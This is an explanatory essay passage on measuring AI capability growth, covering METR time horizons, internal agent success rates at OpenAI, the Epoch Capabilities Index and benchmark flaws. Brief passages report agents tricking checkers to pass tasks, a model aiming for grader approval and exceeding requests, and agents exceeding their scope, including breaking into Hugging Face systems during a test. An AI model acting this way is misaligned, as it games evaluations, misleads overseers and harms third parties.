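$P(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how fast that chance falls with each doubling of task length. When $t = h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter than $h$ by 1.39/$\beta$ doublings.

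The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings shorter, which makes $\beta$ about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. The same curve puts the 95% horizon at just under two minutes, so an agent that sometimes finishes a five-hour task may be dependable only on very short ones.

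The 95% figure is only a rough guide, because a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that better performance on the hardest tasks can lower a model's estimated 80% horizon, and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. This may be why the 80% horizon barely changed between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 while the 50% horizon doubled.

### From minutes to 16 hours

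METR has measured these models on two sets of tasks. The original suite had 170 tasks, and only 14 of them took people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced it in January 2026 with 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. Figures from the two suites belong in separate columns:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon, original suite | 80% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 |
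|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | – | about 4 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | – | at least 16 h |

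The original-suite figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. GPT-5's horizon rose by 56% and Opus 4.5's by 11% when the suite changed, though the models were the same. Comparing GPT-5 on the original suite with Opus 4.6 on the new one would therefore overstate the progress between them.

The figures also depend on how the data are analysed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The table's January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction. METR adds that modelling choices matter more as models come to solve nearly every task in the suite, because few failures remain to show where the curve falls.

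The highest estimates are therefore very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the forum discussion *How to game the METR plot*. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* repeats METR's caution that the 16-hour result for Mythos Preview is noisy, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

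### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR said in its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues added them in November. Time horizons now reportedly double every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, and METR's first study, in 2025, found seven months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, 8-fold if they double every four, and 10-fold if they double every 3.6.

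The update also included two tasks that no program can check. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, the evaluation-design task, no model produced anything useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and called the more creative tests a welcome change.

These two tasks are the best evidence that the exponential trend does not extend to judgement, but they are a narrow sample, and both relate to METR's own line of work. We also can't tell from a score of zero whether the models are getting closer. They may be getting better at designing evaluations without yet producing anything METR's staff would call useful, as may have happened with the arithmetic problems on which small versions of GPT-3 scored zero.

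### How robust is the trend?

METR takes the human time for a task to be the average of the successful attempts, and treats that average as exact. In practice, only a few people may have tried the task, some of them may have failed, and if nobody succeeded METR has to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a forum post from 29 November, carried this uncertainty through to the final results:

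- The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that defeats some people is harder than the successful times suggest.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

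The doubling time stays the same because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, it might record a job that takes a typical professional 20 hours as taking 10, and would then underestimate the horizons of recent models. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR holds.

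A stable doubling time also describes only the past. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the suite 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The same post argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

METR also has to decide how to count runs in which an agent cheats by getting past the checker with a trick. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many such runs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails on 30. Its success rate is 70% if the tricks count as successes, 50% if they count as failures, and 62.5% if METR drops those runs. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, counting the tricks as successes would make the 50% horizon about four times as long as counting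 them as failures. But an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every trick as a failure may underrate it. In June 2026, METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol under more than one of these counting rules and did not consider them robust.

Critics doubt that the measure reflects real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. The reanalysis suggests that the problems with the sample affect the length of the horizons much more than their growth. The complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, and METR itself lists several ways they differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Automatic scoring can also be too generous. *AI Time Horizons Double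 Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the software fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, mostly for poor code quality or for ignoring a project's conventions.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is no test of reliability and that the chart covers only software. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses, not from the models themselves. This last point matters little to someone deciding whether to give an agent a job, since the agent will have those tools. The reliability objection matters more, and OpenAI and Google have published data on their own work that are directly relevant to it.

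### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to a September report, estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's researchers without help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

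Fitting METR's curve through the two success rates for each month gives a rough conversion of these figures to METR's scale. The fit uses the logarithmic midpoint of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 10 min |
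| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so these data can't test the fit, and the 80% values lie far outside their range. Still, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Whether progress on real work looks fast or slow therefore depends on how reliable the agent has to be.

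Success also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the software that runs finished models. Monitoring mostly means reading logs and reporting trouble, which may be why agents succeeded at it most often. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the September data still needed human intervention, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Epoch AI found that none of the models it assessed met the standard of an employee.

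Researchers use agents heavily despite their low success rates. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails half the time can still be worth having if failures are easy to spot and retrying takes little effort.

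### Hours or minutes?

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, would predict horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

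Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to a task. Naam accepts that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four to explain. His comparison also uses the 80% threshold. OpenAI's figures imply little progress at that threshold but rapid progress at 50%.

The mix of tasks may have changed too. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers were giving agents more complex work as the year went on. If tasks of a given length also got harder, then agents improved somewhat even if their success rate stayed flat. Naam's data can't rule this out. To measure it, OpenAI would have to test its new models on an old set of tasks.

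*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay a METR researcher wrote before Naam's, gives evidence in the opposite direction. It reports that agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The essay limits this claim to very well-specified software. A C compiler, for example, has a published standard and many test programs. A researcher's request at OpenAI has neither, so both observations can be correct.

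Another forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, argues that METR's trend understates progress towards human level because it uses a fixed success rate. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring the same success rate at every length holds agents to a stricter standard than people. The argument depends on good measurements of how often people fail, which the post acknowledges METR lacks.

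Time horizons also don't measure whether an agent does what its user wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges the request, does more than it was asked, or aims for whatever an AI grader will score highly. Several times in 2026, agents exceeded the scope people had set for them. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

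### Whole jobs in other occupations

METR's and OpenAI's data concern software and AI research. Two tests from the autumn of 2025 cover many more occupations, and they gave very different results.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared a model's document, spreadsheet or slides with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

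*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the large gap between two tests of the same generation of models is still worth explaining.

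Length explains part of the difference, since the freelance projects took about four times as long. Their deliverables were also harder for a language model to produce or inspect, because a building plan or an animation is not mainly text. The *GDPval* tasks came with everything needed to do them, and the model replied once, so it never had to find out what the client wanted. The scoring differed too. A report can be judged better than a human expert's version and still contain an error that would make a client reject it.

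OpenAI has since produced a second version of *GDPval*, which Mowshowitz lists among the graphs in its GPT-6.2 announcement with the label "internal". Scores on an internal test are harder for outsiders to check.

### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

If agents could finish long research tasks, AI companies should be improving their models faster. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether this was happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the main figures.

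The most precise figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 shortly before. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

METR estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. On the simplest reading, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR stresses that this estimate is uncertain and says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

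The study gives limited evidence that agents now do research on their own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and a faster individual doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount. For example, writing code faster doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run.

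METR also warns that its index may exaggerate the real improvement, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks that training favours. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better by comparison. METR found no serious bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

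Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

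Readers disagree about how significant the study is. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in it, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

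Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which can produce a burst of progress without any change in how research works.

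The two explanations may also overlap. A company that uses more agents pays for more computing power to run them, and at OpenAI's October rate the median researcher's use would come to more than $500,000 over a year of working days. The same money could count as higher spending in one analysis and as AI use in the other. Separating the two explanations would require data on what Anthropic spent on each input and how much research it got in return. METR saw some of these data but could not publish them.

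## Do the gains reflect one general ability?

METR judged Anthropic's pace of progress partly by a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is reasonable only if the benchmarks measure something in common, and to a large extent they seem to. Models that write better software also tend to do better at science questions, mathematics and office work. This could reflect a general ability, or it could be because companies train their models for all of these tasks at once.

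### How the index combines benchmarks

Test designers have long needed to compare students who sat different exams. Their solution, item response theory, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the idea with models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

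where $C_m$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, meaning how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with task length as the difficulty.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

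| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML, which corresponds to an ECI of 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which corresponds to 145. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best combined estimate is about 145.6. This is closer to the ARC-AGI figure because a small difference in capability changes the ARC-AGI score much more, which makes that score more informative.

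Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model with an ECI of 150 isn't "15% better" than one with an ECI of 130.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
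| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the rate METR has measured.

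### How much does one factor explain?

Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlated scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić applied it to two public leaderboards, of 1,232 and 88 models, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. The larger leaderboard used multiple-choice questions and included many variants of the same few base models, so the figure is weak evidence about today's agents. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) fitted better than one.

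Among newer models, Epoch AI found a second pattern that it nicknamed "Claudiness", since Anthropic's models had the most of it. Models high on this factor were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. The scores that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists for November 2026 still show more than one dimension:

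| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |

The models' ranking changes from row to row. If one ability determined every score, the ranking would stay the same, apart from noise. Gemini 4 Carbon comes last at software and first at business workflows. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 4 points at software and by 35 at controlling a robot.

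Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity. For software and mathematics, according to *Domain-specific ECI*, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates only the model's capability from the benchmarks in that field. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with 160 overall.

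A tie on the general index can therefore hide large differences. GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra's pass rate on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal assignments, is more than double Fable's. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. One material factual error, such as an invented citation, gives a submission a score of zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If an assignment contains 20 facts, a model that gets each right 97% of the time passes 54% of assignments, and one that gets each right 93% of the time passes 23%.

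### Why do scores rise together?

The simplest explanation is that the gains reflect one general ability, and pretraining offers some evidence for it. Developers train a model to reduce a single loss on mixed text, and it improves at tasks nobody specifically targeted, as GPT-3 did at arithmetic.

Companies could also be raising each score separately. If a company builds training environments for software, law, spreadsheets and science in the same year, all four scores will rise that year even if no skill carries over from one field to another. The transfer experiments fit this explanation fairly well for reinforcement learning, though they mostly used small models.

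The choice of tests may matter too. People who build benchmarks prefer tasks that a program can score and that current models can partly do, and training favours the same tasks. Epoch AI tries to collect benchmarks that are diverse and economically valuable, but it can only use existing ones. Few benchmarks test skills such as calming an angry customer or noticing that a project should stop, so a weakness in those skills would hardly affect the index.

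A benchmark created after the models had finished training would help separate these explanations. Researchers could use a few models' scores to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope, then predict the other models' scores from their ECI. Developers can't have trained for a test that didn't exist, so accurate predictions would count against the idea that they had raised each score separately. If the new test were much like the old ones, the selection problem would remain. Solving it would require tasks sampled from real work without regard to what models can do.

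*Remote Labor Index*, with its 240 completed freelance projects, comes closer to such a sample than most benchmarks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The best ECI rose from about 150 to 162 over roughly the same period. Putting both points into the formula gives a slope of about 0.17, between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so the gain on freelance work was about what an ordinary benchmark would show. Any two points fit some slope, so this result can't confirm the index, but the fitted formula predicts that a model with an ECI of 167 should complete about 29% of the projects.

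ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, fits less well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on the ECI, at 161.1 and 161.6, yet they scored 7.8% and 30.16% on the games. A half-point difference would produce that gap only if the benchmark's slope were about 15 times that of the original ARC-AGI. The true difference in capability could be several points, since both estimates have wide intervals, and the harness lowered Sol's score. Even so, anyone predicting from ECI alone would have expected nearly equal scores.

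### Strong on hard problems, weak on easy ones

People expect anyone who can do hard tasks to manage easy ones, but language models often don't. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The model was given a small keyboard with no public instructions. It read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games for it on the first try. But the essay also finds areas where the model is much worse than people. These gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts, so they are harder to describe.

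Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on extremely hard problems but has trouble understanding what a user wants. Abilities were also uneven in the vision results, where models that programmed better than most adults still reasoned about shapes like young children.

"Easy" here means easy for people. Human eyesight evolved over a very long time, and people learn to read a colleague's intentions over years of shared work, while a model learns mostly from text and from tasks that a program can check. Gregory Lewis, writing for the research group Forethought in August 2026, imagines a bat scientist who is amazed by human vision and appalled by human echolocation. Tasks ranked by difficulty for people may rank differently for models, so a single scale for both is hard to defend, even if one scale works reasonably well for comparing models.

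### How benchmarks mislead

The index is only as reliable as the scores that go into it. MMLU is the 57-subject exam on which DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher. According to Lee, about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences within that range may be noise.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, had a worse problem. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that models most often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lowered scores, while the leaked problems raised them. A model can score well above 84% only by passing some of the faulty tests, either by luck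 or by remembering the published fix, so a score close to 100% would be suspicious. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. When Dan and colleagues examined its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, they had to repair or remove two thirds of the tasks.

A sound benchmark can also stop being informative. In a study separate from *Connect the Dots*, Chen and other researchers used RL to train language models on a benchmark's training questions, and compared them with models trained directly on its test questions, which is normally cheating. They call the difference in scores the Oracle Performance Gap. On current benchmarks the gap was small, so a better training method has little room to raise the score, and the benchmark can't show whether it is better than an old one. High scores didn't mean that the models had mastered the subject, because the same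 methods struggled when the researchers changed the type of question, its difficulty or the facts it assumed.

Companies also choose which scores to publish. OpenAI's announcement puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The nine missing tasks could shift Fable's average by a few points either way, but probably not by the whole 5.5. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. It can't fully correct for developers who train towards particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively.

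### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

Epoch AI claims that, in theory, a 10-point gain on its index, the ECI, should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Temperature has equal steps of this kind, since a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is the same increase as a rise from 30 °C to 40 °C. Lewis argues that neither the ECI nor any other measure of general AI capability has equal steps in this sense.

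In the ECI, the size of the gap between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. If three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark, the standard logistic curve makes the gap between the second and third 2.0 times the gap between the first and second. Another common S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log, makes it only 1.4 times. Both curves put the models in the same order, and benchmark scores alone often can't show which curve is right. Epoch AI also has to assume that the curves for all benchmarks differ only in position and slope, which Lewis considers doubtful.

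This weakens claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score has risen 90% faster since April 2024, and cites a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons as consistent with this. Lewis points out that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, so the scale may now favour what the new models do best. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and progress appears to speed up where models run out of short tasks. The two accelerations could therefore be the same measurement artefact, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. His objection also applies to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, because that estimate assumes equal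 steps too.

Time horizons may not avoid the problem, even though an hour is always the same length. Lewis calculates that each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model solves roughly doubles its horizon, so steady gains in score look exponential when METR expresses them as time. If horizons measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis therefore doubts that hours are the right unit for capability, but he concedes that they may be a better unit for economic usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour.

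Even without equal steps between scores, the index supports a rough ranking of models. GPT-5.5 Pro is very likely more capable than GPT-4, whichever curve Epoch AI uses, but whether it is more capable than Fable 5 is uncertain because their intervals overlap. Readers can also tell large gaps from small ones, just as most people would agree that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than the United States and Iceland do.

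For anything more exact, Lewis recommends asking about specific outcomes, such as security incidents, insurance premiums or what customers will pay for a better model. The sixfold rise in freelance projects that agents could complete is one such result. Employers can use this number, but it doesn't mean the agents became six times as capable.

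## Will more of the same training lead to general capability?

Scores on the Epoch index have climbed for years while companies trained larger models on more data and in more environments. Some of the inventors of these methods disagree about whether continuing this way will produce a system that can do nearly any intellectual job. They mostly accept the benchmark results but disagree about what those results leave out.

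### Amodei and Pachocki: the recipe is working

In 2017 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He claimed that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that developers can keep scaling. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said he still believed this, and that reinforcement learning follows the same pattern as pretraining.

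Amodei argues for generalisation by analogy with GPT-1 and GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could do things nobody had shown it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by a rough linear regression. Amodei expects RL to generalise in the same way as companies move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says companies build RL environments to get enough variety for the model to generalise, and don't need one for every skill.

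Dario Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years there will be "a country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in intellect and can do digital work. He also had a hunch, at about 50%, that it would take one to three years.

Jakub Pachocki is just as confident about computing power but gives RL a smaller role. In his November post for OpenAI, he describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and RL as one of several ways to bring them out. If he is right, the base model matters more than the variety of environments. He also thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

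In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation. He adds that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing people at enough things, without matching them at everything. His forecast could therefore come true without the general capability that Amodei describes.

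### Silver and Sutton: learn from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, who developed many of the main RL methods, published "Welcome to the Era of Experience" in 2025. They argue that a system that imitates people also inherits their mistakes. A model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and it could discover its error only by testing its ideas against the world. Their example of a better method is AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics system, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated some 100 million more through RL.

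Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards based on measured results. A health agent, for example, would be rewarded based on changes in the user's sleep or resting heart rate, rather than a rater's opinion of its advice. They predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems", as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

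Sutton has since gone further and called language models the wrong starting point. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that they predict what a person would say rather than what will happen as a result, and that their parameters do not change when events are unexpected. Patel suggested that imitation could supply a starting point for later learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who began with human knowledge had always become locked into that approach and lost to more scalable methods.

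Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they explain what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

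This is why Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Javed's example is a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Engineers can't simulate the right training data until they understand the problem, whereas a drone that learns from its own flights doesn't need them to understand it first. When the interviewer pointed out that self-driving companies train largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators to match real roads. He wants the agent to make those corrections itself.

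Javed's claim that people have to decide what good synthetic data looks like is weaker now that language models write and repair training environments by the thousand. People still design the process and choose what it should produce, so his point holds better for problems that no expert understands yet.

### LeCun: predict the world, not the text

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks that made image recognition work, thinks that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, because text contains too little information about the world. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs with a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

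In his talks he often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{6} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

That is about as much data as the text used to train a very large language model. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those bytes add nothing new, which weakens the comparison. Children born blind also learn to reason well. LeCun replies that the redundancy in vision is useful, because a system can learn by prediction only if some of its input is predictable from the rest.

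His alternative is a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. In the design he favours, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), one network turns the present scene $x$ into a summary $s_x$, and another turns a later scene $y$ into a summary $s_y$. A third network, the predictor, estimates the later summary from the earlier one and the action $a$. Training reduces

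$$L = \lVert \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, a) - s_y \rVert$$

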